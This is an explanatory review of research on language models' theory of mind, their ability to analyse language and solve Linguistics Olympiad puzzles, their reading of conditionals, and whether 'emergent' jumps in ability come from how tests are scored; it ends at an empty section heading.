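False-belief tasks cover only a small part of theory of mind. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 and people a broader set of established tests. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal speech. But the tests came from earlier publications, which were probably in GPT-4's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote new questions to avoid this problem, and GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on them. Familiarity may have helped GPT-4 on the older tests, or the new questions may have been harder.

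Adults also keep track of beliefs about beliefs, as when Ann suspects that Bob hopes that Cal believes that Dee wants to resign. This example is fourth-order because it nests four mental states. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested theory of mind from the second to the sixth order. They wrote seven new stories of about 200 words, on subjects such as rivalry at work and marital infidelity, and asked whether statements about the characters were true or false.

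GPT-4 got 88.6 per cent of the statements right and people got 90.4 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-3.5 got 52.5 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The human score is hard to match because Street and colleagues counted only the majority answer of about 50 people for each version of each statement, which is usually more reliable than one person's answer. They tested GPT-4 in January 2024, so the model had this ability two years before the results appeared in a journal.

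Their paper also reports that GPT-4 outperformed adults at the sixth order, scoring 92.9 per cent against 82.1. This claim is weak because the researchers' own statistical test found no significant difference at that order, and each score covers only 14 statements, which they presented in four slightly different ways. At the fifth order, adults did significantly better than GPT-4, scoring 98.2 per cent against 82.1.

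### What the models learned

OpenAI has not published the size or training data of GPT-4, so nobody outside the company can say what made the difference. Kouwenhoven and colleagues instead tested 17 open models of various sizes, some only pretrained and others also post-trained. They used 12 stories about moved objects, each in 16 versions. The main character either sees the move or misses it. The last sentence, which the model has to complete, contains either "thinks" ("John thinks the wine is in the") or an action ("John goes to get the wine from the"). The researchers also varied the order of the two places in the story, so that a model could not succeed by always naming the last one mentioned.

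Larger models did better on stories about false beliefs but worse on stories about true ones. The pattern is clear in OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. The researchers found none of the test stories in that data. The table shows the share of correct answers after pretraining. Guessing would get half of them right.

| Size of OLMo 2 (parameters) | False belief, action | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, action | True belief, "thinks" |
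|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

When the sentence contained "thinks", the largest model got nearly every false belief right but only about a third of the true ones. It usually answered as if the character was mistaken, even when the character had watched the object being moved. People often use "thinks" for beliefs that may be wrong, and the models probably learned this from text. When the sentence contained an action, the seven-billion-parameter model made the opposite mistake and nearly always named the place where the object really was. Each of these biases produces a high score on half of the test. In the sentences with an action, the largest model came closest to tracking what the character knew, getting 83 per cent of the false beliefs and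 75 per cent of the true ones right. In an earlier study, people got 83 per cent of the false-belief questions right.

These results do not undermine GPT-4's score on Kosinski's tasks. His sentences described actions, such as Sam phoning a friend or John looking for the cat, so GPT-4 could not have relied on the word "thinks". It also had to pass the true-belief controls that the open models made errors on.

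Both kinds of post-training raised the overall score, but models trained to follow instructions depended somewhat less on the word "thinks", while reasoning models depended on it more. Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured only which place a model gave a higher probability as the next word, so the reasoning models could not write a chain of thought first. They might do better when they can.

OLMo 2 scored above 80 per cent on a test of grammar within the first 1 per cent of its pretraining text, but needed 12.5 per cent of it to do better than chance on a false-belief test. After that, its false-belief score kept fluctuating, while its grammar score stayed stable.

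Sahin and colleagues studied how two models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion, reach their answers. They examined attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, she sees it move. For each head in turn, the researchers took its output during one story, inserted it into the same head during the other, and measured how far the model's answer shifted.

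Two groups of attention heads mattered. The first, about two-thirds of the way through Qwen's network, detects whether Alice's belief is out of date. The second, later in the network, retrieves the place, which is Elm Avenue if her belief is out of date and Juniper Lane if it isn't.

The heads that detect an outdated belief are largely the same ones that respond to an outdated photograph or an outdated copy of a list in a computer program. Sahin and colleagues tested this by replacing Alice with a photograph of the truck, taken before or after the move. They also used short programs in which one list is either a separate copy of another, and so keeps its old contents, or a second name for the same list. The heads' effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.87 between beliefs and code, where 1 would be a perfect match.

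The researchers then measured how the activity of these heads changes when a photograph is out of date, and added that change while the model read about Alice. This shifted the model's prediction of where she would go slightly more than the change from stories about beliefs did. The change from computer code had 75 per cent of the effect. Transfer to code was weaker, at 36 to 39 per cent, so the three tasks do not share everything.

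Memory of familiar stories does not easily explain this, because a computer program does not resemble a story. The models also do not seem to rely on machinery specific to reasoning about minds. The human brain, by contrast, has a region, the right temporoparietal junction, that responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. However, Sahin and colleagues used only three simple story templates, and they note that other attention heads might still be specific to beliefs.

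Whether such a mechanism amounts to theory of mind depends on what the term requires. Researchers disagree about this, according to a 2025 article by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman that Street and colleagues cite. Some ask only that a model behave as people do, while others think it should also compute the answer in a similar way. On the behavioural view, GPT-4 had a good deal of theory of mind by 2023, even if the same mechanism also handles photographs. Those who require human-like computation can accept all of GPT-4's scores and still doubt that it has theory of mind. The mechanism also matters for predicting what else a model can do, because a detector of outdated information will help with false beliefs but may be of little use for working out what someone wants.

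### Acting on beliefs

A model can also answer correctly while being wrong about what someone believes. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, then moves it to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box, yet also answer that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models to list every character's relevant beliefs in 895 stories. The best model scored about 62 out of 100 on a measure that penalises missing and superfluous beliefs. Models were particularly weak at working out which character had which information. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key, after the researchers had compared its work with human answers for 21 stories, so some apparent errors may be disagreements with Claude.

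People mostly use their understanding of others to decide what to do. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models can do this by asking them to make characters believe particular things. A model might have to make Sally believe that a marble is in the basket when it is in a box. It can move objects and send people in and out of rooms, so it has to get Sally out of the room before it moves the marble. The researchers also wrote a story for each goal and asked the models questions about the beliefs in it. The table compares the two versions of 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

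| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three models answered questions about beliefs well but brought about the right beliefs in fewer than half of the tasks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was about equally good at both. In 74 tasks, it brought about the right beliefs after getting a question about those beliefs wrong. This would be unexpected if acting required everything that answering does, plus some planning. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks that require acting.

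GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform the 40 human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results did not differ significantly from theirs. The comparison is rough, because people dragged objects around a screen while the models chose from a list of commands. GPT-5's success also depended more on the setting, such as whether the same kind of task took place in a hotel or a hospital. And the characters were unusually easy to manipulate, since they went wherever the model sent them and did nothing on their own.

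Cooperation with a partner is a different challenge. In a game that Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, designed, two copies of the same model play, for example, a tailor and a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. The best choice depends on what each player knows:

- If both know the other's job, they should choose "stitches", which suits both jobs.
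- If only the tailor knows the other's job, the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. Both should choose "scalpel".
- If neither knows, they should ignore their own jobs and choose "bicycle".

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly all games of the first two types. When only one player knew the other's job, most of the 14 models succeeded in just 20 to 30 per cent of games. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6 per cent of the time, so the models showed some understanding, but not much. Usually the informed player failed to allow for the other's ignorance. When neither player knew the other's job, most models nearly always failed unless the prompt told them to consider what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction.

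Twelve of the 14 models were open and had at most 31 billion parameters, so the poor results mainly concern small models. Rocca and colleagues also did not test people, and it is far from obvious that a real tailor and surgeon would both choose "bicycle". Sahin and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models did worse than people at Decrypto, a word game in which players have to consider what their teammates and opponents know.

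Models have done better in competition. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had models and people play an employee who decides in each round whether to work or shirk. A computer program played the employer, who decides whether to inspect, and adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points, far fewer than people. When prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing, it averaged 27.8, about as many as people. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 without that instruction, not significantly different from the human result.

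GPT-5 clearly did better than people when each played rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned to different depths about their opponent. As the programs became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better. However, people had three seconds for each move, while GPT-5 could reason before it chose. The programs also followed fixed rules, so a player could win by working out the rule without treating the opponent as someone with beliefs.

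## When could they analyse language as well as use it?

English speakers pronounce the plural ending as "s" in "cats" and as "z" in "dogs". Almost all of them get this right, but few could state the rule, which depends on whether the vocal cords vibrate during the sound before the ending. Speakers follow the rule as part of using the language, but they need metalinguistic ability to state it.

Children speak in sophisticated ways before they can make explicit judgements about grammar, as Lupyan (2025) points out in *Large language models have learned to use language*. Language models that have only been pretrained show a similar gap. The probabilities they assign to sentences reveal a good sense of what is grammatical, but the models seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical when asked. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that a model can have learned grammar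 without passing metalinguistic tests, which would confuse many people too. It adds that a model may use an entirely different system to answer questions about language than to write ordinary text. If so, a model's fluent writing was never good evidence that it would soon be able to analyse language.

Some linguists doubted that language models would ever be able to analyse language. In 2023 Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued in *The New York Times* that the true explanations of language are too complicated to learn "just by marinating in big data". Quanta Magazine's *AI Models Analyze Language As Well As a Human Expert* interprets this as a claim that models may use language well but cannot analyse it in a sophisticated way. Researchers can test that claim by giving a model new sentences to analyse. It is harder to test whether a model could discover an explanation that linguists had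 not already published, because linguistics textbooks are probably in its training data.

### Drawing trees and finding sound rules

Early tests required fairly simple knowledge. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) describes the first public collection of metalinguistic questions, with more than 70,000 questions that learners of English had posted on two online forums. Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes wanted to know whether models could do the work of a linguist. In the 2025 version of their study, *Large linguistic models* (first posted in 2023), they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and o1-preview.

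The test used 120 new items, so that no model could have memorised the answers. There were 30 ambiguous sentences, 30 sentences with phrases nested inside phrases of the same kind, 30 sentences with a word or phrase moved out of its basic position, and 30 small invented languages. Three linguistics graduate students marked each part of each model's answers right or wrong, and the majority mark was used.

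One of the ambiguous sentences was "Eliza wanted her cast out." Eliza may want to be rid of a plaster cast, or she may want a woman expelled. The models had to say whether the sentence was ambiguous and draw a syntax tree for each meaning. A syntax tree shows which words belong together, and the two meanings group them differently:

- Eliza wanted [her cast] [out].
- Eliza wanted [her] [cast out].

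In the first grouping, "her cast" is a noun phrase. In the second, "cast out" is a verb phrase and "her" refers to the person Eliza wants to expel.

All four models described the sentence as ambiguous, but only o1 drew two acceptable trees. GPT-3.5 labelled "her cast" or "her cast out" as a noun phrase in both of its trees. GPT-4 gave the same meaning twice in different words, and its second tree left out "cast". Llama 3.1 labelled "Eliza wanted" as a verb.

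The nested sentences tested recursion, which many linguists regard as a defining feature of human language. One was "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented." Here "Nietzsche wrote" sits inside a clause about the prose, which sits inside a sentence about the worldview. Such sentences are grammatical, but they are so hard to follow that people almost never produce them, so the models can't have seen many examples. The models had to draw the syntax tree, name the type of recursion and add another layer. o1 correctly added a layer by changing the writer of the prose from Nietzsche to "the philosopher Nietzsche admired", which puts a clause about admiring inside the clause about writing.

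The third group tested what linguists call movement. In "When do you think she will arrive?", the word "when" asks about the time of arrival, so in many theories it starts out next to "arrive" and moves to the front. The tree has to mark where "when" started. o1 did this correctly, GPT-3.5 showed no movement, and Llama 3.1 scrambled the words.

Each invented language consisted of 40 words that followed a hidden sound rule. One language included the words "affo", "pozzija", "amessi" and "uvvilis". Its rule was that fricatives, which are sounds such as f, v, s and z made by forcing air through a narrow gap, become long between two vowels. The spelling shows a long fricative by doubling the letter. In "uvvilis", the v is long because it is between two vowels, the s is short because it is at the end of the word, and the l is short because it isn't a fricative.

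The full answer, which o1 gave, is that fricatives become long between vowels. GPT-4 correctly stated that fricatives become long but placed the change before unstressed vowels, although the data contained no information about stress. Llama 3.1 answered that the consonants lengthen before any vowel, which the word "hao" contradicts. GPT-3.5 proposed seven rules and missed the lengthening.

The table shows the share of the 30 items in each group that the models got right.

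| Subtask | o1 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a sentence is ambiguous | nearly all | nearly all |
| Draw trees for both meanings | 63% | 33% or less |
| Say whether a sentence is recursive | 90% | 100% |
| Draw the tree of a recursive sentence | 87% | about 36% |
| Draw a tree that shows movement | 93% | 20 to 27% |
| Sound rule: which sounds change, and into what | about 68% | about 68% for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, less for GPT-3.5 |
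| Sound rule: where the change happens | 63% | under 14% |

On the two remaining subtasks, naming the type of recursion and adding a layer, all the models scored between 53 and 100 per cent, and OpenAI's models improved gradually from one generation to the next. The jump therefore occurred only in drawing trees and finding where a sound rule applies.

The high scores for spotting ambiguity and recursion are weaker evidence than they seem, because all 30 sentences in the first group were ambiguous and all 30 in the second were recursive. A model that answered yes every time would have got full marks. The sound-rule prompts also gave away part of the answer by listing the sounds to look at, in both short and long forms, though they contained no hint about where the change happens. The older models did well mainly where the prompt contained hints or a guess was likely to be right.

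o1's lead is better established for some tasks than for others. It did significantly better than each of the other models on recursion trees, movement trees and the place where a sound rule applies. On ambiguity trees, it beat the average of the other three, but its lead over each one separately could have been chance.

Beguš and colleagues suggest that o1 succeeded because of its chain of thought. Their experiment can't confirm this, because o1 was also newer than the other models and may have differed from them in other ways. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the languages were invented. o1 even found some rules that are rare or absent in real languages, including the lengthening of fricatives.

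In 2023 the three linguists credited GPT-4 with the ability to produce valid linguistic analyses. In 2025 they concluded that GPT-4 could not do so consistently and that o1 might be the first model with metalinguistic abilities. GPT-4 could produce some correct analyses, so 2023 is a defensible date if occasional success is enough, but no model usually succeeded until o1-preview in September 2024.

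These results refute the claim that language models cannot analyse language in a sophisticated way. David Mortensen, a computational linguist at Carnegie Mellon University who was not involved in the study, told Quanta Magazine that the results looked like "an invalidation" of the view that models are not really doing language. But o1 applied a theory of syntax that people had already worked out and written down. According to the article, no model had yet taught linguists anything new about language, so Chomsky's point about discovering explanations remained open.

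### Solving puzzles in unfamiliar languages

Linguistics Olympiads, contests for secondary-school students, come closer to discovery. A puzzle gives some sentences in a language that the contestants are unlikely to know, along with translations, and they have to work out enough of the grammar to translate new ones. Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *UNVEILING*, use an example in Bangime, a language of Mali. Three of its sentences end as follows:

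- "The person hits me" ends in *dara*.
- "We hit the bird" ends in *nɛdara*.
- "We hear you" ends in *nɛno*.

The verb evidently comes last. *Dara* means "hit", *no* means "hear", and the verb takes the prefix *nɛ-* when the subject is "we". To translate "We hear the bird", a solver can take the sentence about hitting the bird and replace *dara* with *no*.

Most models that Choudhary and colleagues tested solved all the Bangime problems except the one that involved the prefix. In general, models did worse the more a puzzle depended on the internal structure of words. Two former contestants labelled the grammatical features in 64 puzzles from 41 languages, and the researchers compared these labels with ten models' scores. Every model fully solved an Engenni puzzle that didn't involve the internal structure of words, while none solved more than one question in Ayutla Mixe, where words have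 many meaningful parts. Models also did better when a language shared features with English.

Marking the boundaries between the parts of words raised the scores of the better models, so some of their difficulty was in dividing up the words rather than in reasoning. None of the ten models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, had reasoning training, so the study describes the weaknesses of that generation.

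The best-known benchmark of this kind is LINGOLY, which contains 1,133 problems from 90 United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad puzzles at five levels of difficulty. *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2025) compared o1 with average contestants and with Claude Opus, the best model when the benchmark appeared in 2024. At the easiest level, both models were far ahead of the contestants. On word structure, for example, Claude Opus scored 92 per cent and o1 89, compared with 44 for contestants. The table gives scores at the hardest level.

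| Topic | Average contestant | Claude Opus | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 37% | 25% | 31% |
| Word structure | 44% | 25% | 49% |
| Sentence structure | 47% | 30% | 51% |
| Meaning | 33% | 42% | 58% |

Claude Opus did much worse than the contestants on word and sentence structure, while o1 did slightly better than them. People still clearly outperformed o1 on the hardest puzzles about writing systems, scoring 45 per cent to its 25. But there were only five of these puzzles, and the models had to read the unfamiliar symbols from images, so weak vision may have contributed to the gap.

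A model can also score well on a puzzle because it learned the language in training. o1 got 19 puzzles entirely right, mostly easier ones in well-documented languages such as Italian, Turkish and Finnish. GPT-4o could still translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh after researchers removed the examples it was supposed to learn from.

In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by replacing the letters of each language according to a fixed scheme, which hid the familiar words but kept the grammar. Experts had to design a separate set of permitted replacements for every puzzle, because careless swaps could make one unsolvable. In Turkish, for instance, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after e or i and *-suz* after o or u. The two vowels in each pair sound similar, which helps a solver notice the pattern. The replacements may therefore exchange one pair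 for another but must not split a pair.

The researchers made up to six disguised versions of each of 82 puzzles. The best models scored about 59 per cent on the originals, while the highest score on the disguised versions was 48 per cent, by GPT-5. It scored 81 per cent on the easiest disguised puzzles and 31 per cent on the hardest. Scores also fell on puzzles from 2025 that were not yet public, so memorisation of the originals cannot be the only reason for the drop.

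Some of the drop may have come from the strangeness of the disguised text. To check this, Khouja and colleagues gave six fairly easy puzzles to 172 people, with the text disguised in half of the conditions. People scored 5.7 per cent lower with the disguise. The best models lost about 11 points, so knowledge of the languages probably accounts for some of their success on the originals. However, the two figures come from different sets of puzzles, and no one has measured the human drop on hard ones.

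Models soon did much better than average contestants on the undisguised puzzles. In October 2025 Majmudar, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles with paired translations, like the Bangime one (*From Rosetta to Match-Up*, 2026). On the eight harder puzzles in their main comparison, GPT-5 averaged 70 per cent and Gemini 81 per cent. British contestants had averaged about 38 per cent on the same puzzles. Both models scored below two American students with a strong record in such contests, who averaged 94 per cent.

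The models were much less reliable when they had to match shuffled translations to their sentences. On two hard puzzles about word structure, GPT-5 fell from 78 per cent to 2 per cent and Gemini from 93 per cent to zero. The models tended either to solve a matching puzzle completely or to fail almost completely. The two students showed a similar pattern and averaged 50 per cent on the same two puzzles. A solver needs a few secure matches to work out the rest, and short phrases offer few clues, such as repeated words or names, for finding them.

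The strongest evidence comes from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, where 255 students from 46 countries had six hours to solve five problems. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the same problems before they were published. Members of the contest's official jury then graded five sets of answers by the same rules as the students' answers, without knowing which system had written them.

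| Contestant | Points |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 |
| Lowest gold medal | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 |
| Lowest silver medal | 58.4 |
| Lowest honourable mention | 35.3 |
| Best answers from four mid-sized open models | 20.3 |
| Best small system entered in a public competition | 5.9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 would have finished fourth. Even when the researchers used the official solutions to pick the best of the four open models' answers to each task, the combined result was worse than at least half of the students'. The small systems were limited to 30 minutes on a single modest chip, so their scores reflect those limits as well as weaker models. The jury did not grade larger open models, but they did better on an automatic measure, on which Kimi K2.6 scored 45 and Claude 75.

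Knowledge of the languages explains little of this result. The five problems involved Yup'ik, Yélî Dnye, Iquito, Sakurabiat and Komnzo, which have little text online. When Sánchez and colleagues removed the languages' names and background details from the problems, the scores of the seven models they tested did not change significantly. However, the test was small and could have missed a real effect of several points.

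The jury awards points for explanations as well as translations. It found that students tended to build one compact analysis that covered all the data, while models often reasoned from one question to the next. In the Yélî Dnye problem, Gemini wrote that the names of objects come from colour words. Asked directly in a later question how the colour words arise, it correctly answered that some are formed by repeating the names of objects. The researchers had asked for a separate explanation with every question, which may have encouraged such contradictions. But no model identified a general pattern that some students found, that an *-a-* in Komnzo verbs marks events in the less recent past.

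### Understanding what people mean by "if"

A model that is good at working out grammar does not necessarily interpret ordinary sentences as people do. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, using conditionals, which are sentences that contain "if". Someone who says "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" usually implies that there will be no money otherwise. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" has no such implication, because the pizza is there either way. Linguists call the second type a biscuit conditional.

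The researchers gave the same short stories, in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, to 313 people and 25 models. In one story, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but nobody has mowed it. The question is whether Paul got the money, and the expected answer is no. In another, John is not hungry, and Mary says that if he is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. The question is whether there is pizza, and the expected answer is yes.

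People gave the expected answer more than 88 per cent of the time for ordinary conditionals and 57 per cent for biscuit conditionals. Most models applied a single reading to both types. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed formal logic, in which nothing follows from an "if" sentence when its condition is false. Eight others read every "if" as "only if". One of these, Llama 3.3, gave the expected answer for 97 per cent of ordinary conditionals but only 17 per cent of biscuit ones. Reasoning models did no better than the other models.

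The scores exaggerate how badly the strongest models did. Paul might have earned €50 for some other job, so a model that declines to conclude anything from Mary's promise is applying strict logic rather than making an error. The scoring also ranks Llama 3.3 far above GPT-5, although each applied a single rule throughout. People gave the expected answer to biscuit conditionals only slightly more than half the time, so that answer is an unreliable standard for judging any single reply.

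Unlike people, most models treated the two kinds of sentence the same way, and this rigidity is harder to explain away. Morosi and colleagues ran their tests in October and November 2025, when GPT-5 was already scoring well above the average contestant on Olympiad puzzles. They asked the models only to interpret the sentences, not to explain how the two kinds of conditional differ, so some models may have been able to describe a distinction they did not apply.

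## Do sudden jumps come from the way tests are scored?

Different researchers get different counts of how often abilities appear suddenly. The largest count covers BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 language model tests released in 2022. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of these tests by hand, according to how scores changed as models grew.

| Pattern | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
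| Near chance in small models, well above it in large ones | 67 | Spotting irony, recognising sarcasm, "strange stories" about social situations, linguistics puzzles |
| Smooth improvement | 58 | Subject–verb agreement, translating an invented language, simple arithmetic |
| Near chance in every model | 45 | Sudoku, finding checkmate in one move |
| Other | 40 | Detecting dark humour, choosing a funny misspelling of a famous name, reasoning about what people know |

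Among the tests on which larger models did better, jumps were slightly more common than smooth improvement. Sorting the tests required a judgement about what counts as near chance. For example, BIG-bench's developers had treated a test on the periodic table as a clear jump, while Wei and colleagues listed it as smooth. The jumps followed no obvious pattern. Social reasoning and emotional understanding were among the categories where jumps were most common, but most categories contained fewer than twenty tests. Arithmetic, the source of the best-known examples, had relatively few jumps.

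Jumps probably seem more common than they are because people remember them more easily than gradual improvements. People notice when a model can suddenly explain a joke, but hardly anyone notices when a slightly larger model gets slightly better at subject–verb agreement. Humour, theory of mind and linguistic analysis became famous partly because they came late, so they are a biased sample for judging how abilities usually develop.

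BIG-bench's developers used a formula instead of judgement. For each test they calculated a "breakthroughness":

breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / (median change from one model size to the next).

Breakthroughness is negative if the lowest score belongs to a larger model than the highest. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The changes are 5, 10 and 70 points, with a median of 10, so the breakthroughness is the total rise of 85 points divided by 10, or 8.5. If the scores had risen from 5 to 90 in three equal steps, it would be 3. The developers also noticed that some jumps disappeared when they gave credit for partly correct answers.

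### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned that observation into a general explanation, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They start from the fact that loss falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p that a model produces the right token is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. Suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long, that the test gives credit only if every token is right, and that mistakes are independent. Then:

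share of answers fully right ≈ p^L

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p).

For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures give very different pictures of the same models:

| Probability that each token is right | Answers fully right | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Between the first two rows, the model eliminates three of its five mistakes, but its share of fully correct answers rises by only 11 percentage points. Between the second row and the last, it eliminates about two more, and the share rises by almost 80 points. A graph of fully correct answers would show a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, even though the model itself did not change suddenly.

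Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not really independent. A model that gets one digit of a sum right may be more likely to get the others right. More answers will then be fully correct than the formula predicts, and the score will climb less steeply.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide progress, even though the answer is a single letter. A model gets the mark if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. Suppose the most likely wrong option has a probability of 40 per cent. Models that give the correct option 10, 25 and 39 per cent will all score zero on that question, and a model that gives it 41 per cent will get full marks. But models would normally start getting different questions right at different sizes, so the average score on a whole test will jump only if this happens for many questions at about the same size.

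Small tests make gradual improvement even harder to see. A model that gets each token right half the time will get about one ten-token answer in 1,000 fully right. On a test of 100 such questions, it will score zero about nine times in ten and appear to lack the ability altogether. One of the BIG-bench tests that Wei and colleagues examined has only 32 questions. On a test of that length with four options per question, a guesser's score would typically vary by about eight percentage points through luck alone, enough to hide a modest improvement.

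### Tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues asked four GPT-3 models of different sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only fully correct answers, the scores for longer answers jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each one. By this measure, called edit distance, the models improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

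They also looked at which of BIG-bench's 39 main scoring rules produced jumps. At most five did, by the breakthroughness formula. Two rules accounted for more than 92 per cent of the BIG-bench cases on Wei's list of emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the correct option has the highest probability. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests use those two rules. If nearly all tests use them, nearly all jumps would occur under them whatever the cause. Berti and colleagues also object that Schaeffer's cut-off for a jump, a breakthroughness of 100, is so strict that their own example, a leap from 20 to 90 per cent, would fall far short.

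Schaeffer and colleagues tested this more directly with LaMDA, an early family of Google models whose answers were public. They rescored some of its multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers, and the jumps disappeared. But Berti and colleagues point out that this covered only three tests, one of which had shown no jump under the original scoring.

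Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in networks that work with images. Some of these networks compressed photographs and then reconstructed them, and their average error fell smoothly as they grew. When the researchers counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen limit, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks, which identified handwritten characters, improved gradually when each character was scored separately but abruptly when every character in a series had to be right. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but they can't show that one created any particular jump in a language model.

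Chance may also have produced some of the published jumps. By Schaeffer and colleagues' count, BIG-bench has around 220 tests, 40 scoring rules and ten model families, which allows tens of thousands of combinations. Anyone who looks through all of them will find a few jumps that arose by chance.

The paper concludes that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but states that this does not show that language models cannot have any. Schaeffer was less cautious in an interview with HAI, Stanford's AI institute: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

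### What the smooth curves measure

Partial credit helps only if it rewards the skill being tested. Berti and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sum 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. The answer 2724 is wrong by 7,000, but its edit distance from the right answer is only one because a single digit differs. Edit distance also improves when a model learns that the answer should have four digits, which has little to do with addition.

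Loss can also improve without a model getting better at the task. Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-bench tests on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. In all six, the loss on the correct answers was already falling while the scores were still near chance, which seems to support the mirage explanation. But in the three multiple-choice tests, the loss on the wrong answers fell too. Larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, so they were less often badly wrong, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two losses separated only at about the model size where the scores rose.

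In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps during training. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and saved a copy of each roughly every 43 billion tokens. They gave each copy 12 tests and compared its scores with its pretraining loss.

Copies with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four consisted of exam questions and school mathematics problems, in English and Chinese. On these, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved gradually. Since loss falls smoothly with size, a threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size. (The value of 2.2 isn't comparable with the losses of GPT-3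 and Chinchilla, because loss depends on the text and on how a program divides it into tokens.)

Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct option stayed at chance until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but for an uninteresting reason. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better:

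- A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100 per cent averages 1.5.
- A model that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75.

A model can improve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident, even if it gets no better at picking the right answer. Before the threshold, Du and colleagues' models scored no better than 0.75, the score for giving four options equal probability, so they had at most stopped being overconfident. LaMDA's smooth Brier scores may partly reflect the same change.

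This is the best evidence that some jumps do not come from scoring, but it shows that improvement began suddenly, not that models suddenly became competent. Du and colleagues also used continuous measures only for the exam questions, so the exact-match rule could still explain the threshold in mathematics.

One can also accept Schaeffer's calculation and still reply that users care about whether an answer is fully correct. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong or sends a phone call to the wrong person. Schaeffer and colleagues grant that the best measure depends on what people want. The jump from 11 to 90 per cent in the table above is real for somebody who wants to rely on the model, but it isn't evidence that the model began to work in a new way.

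### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

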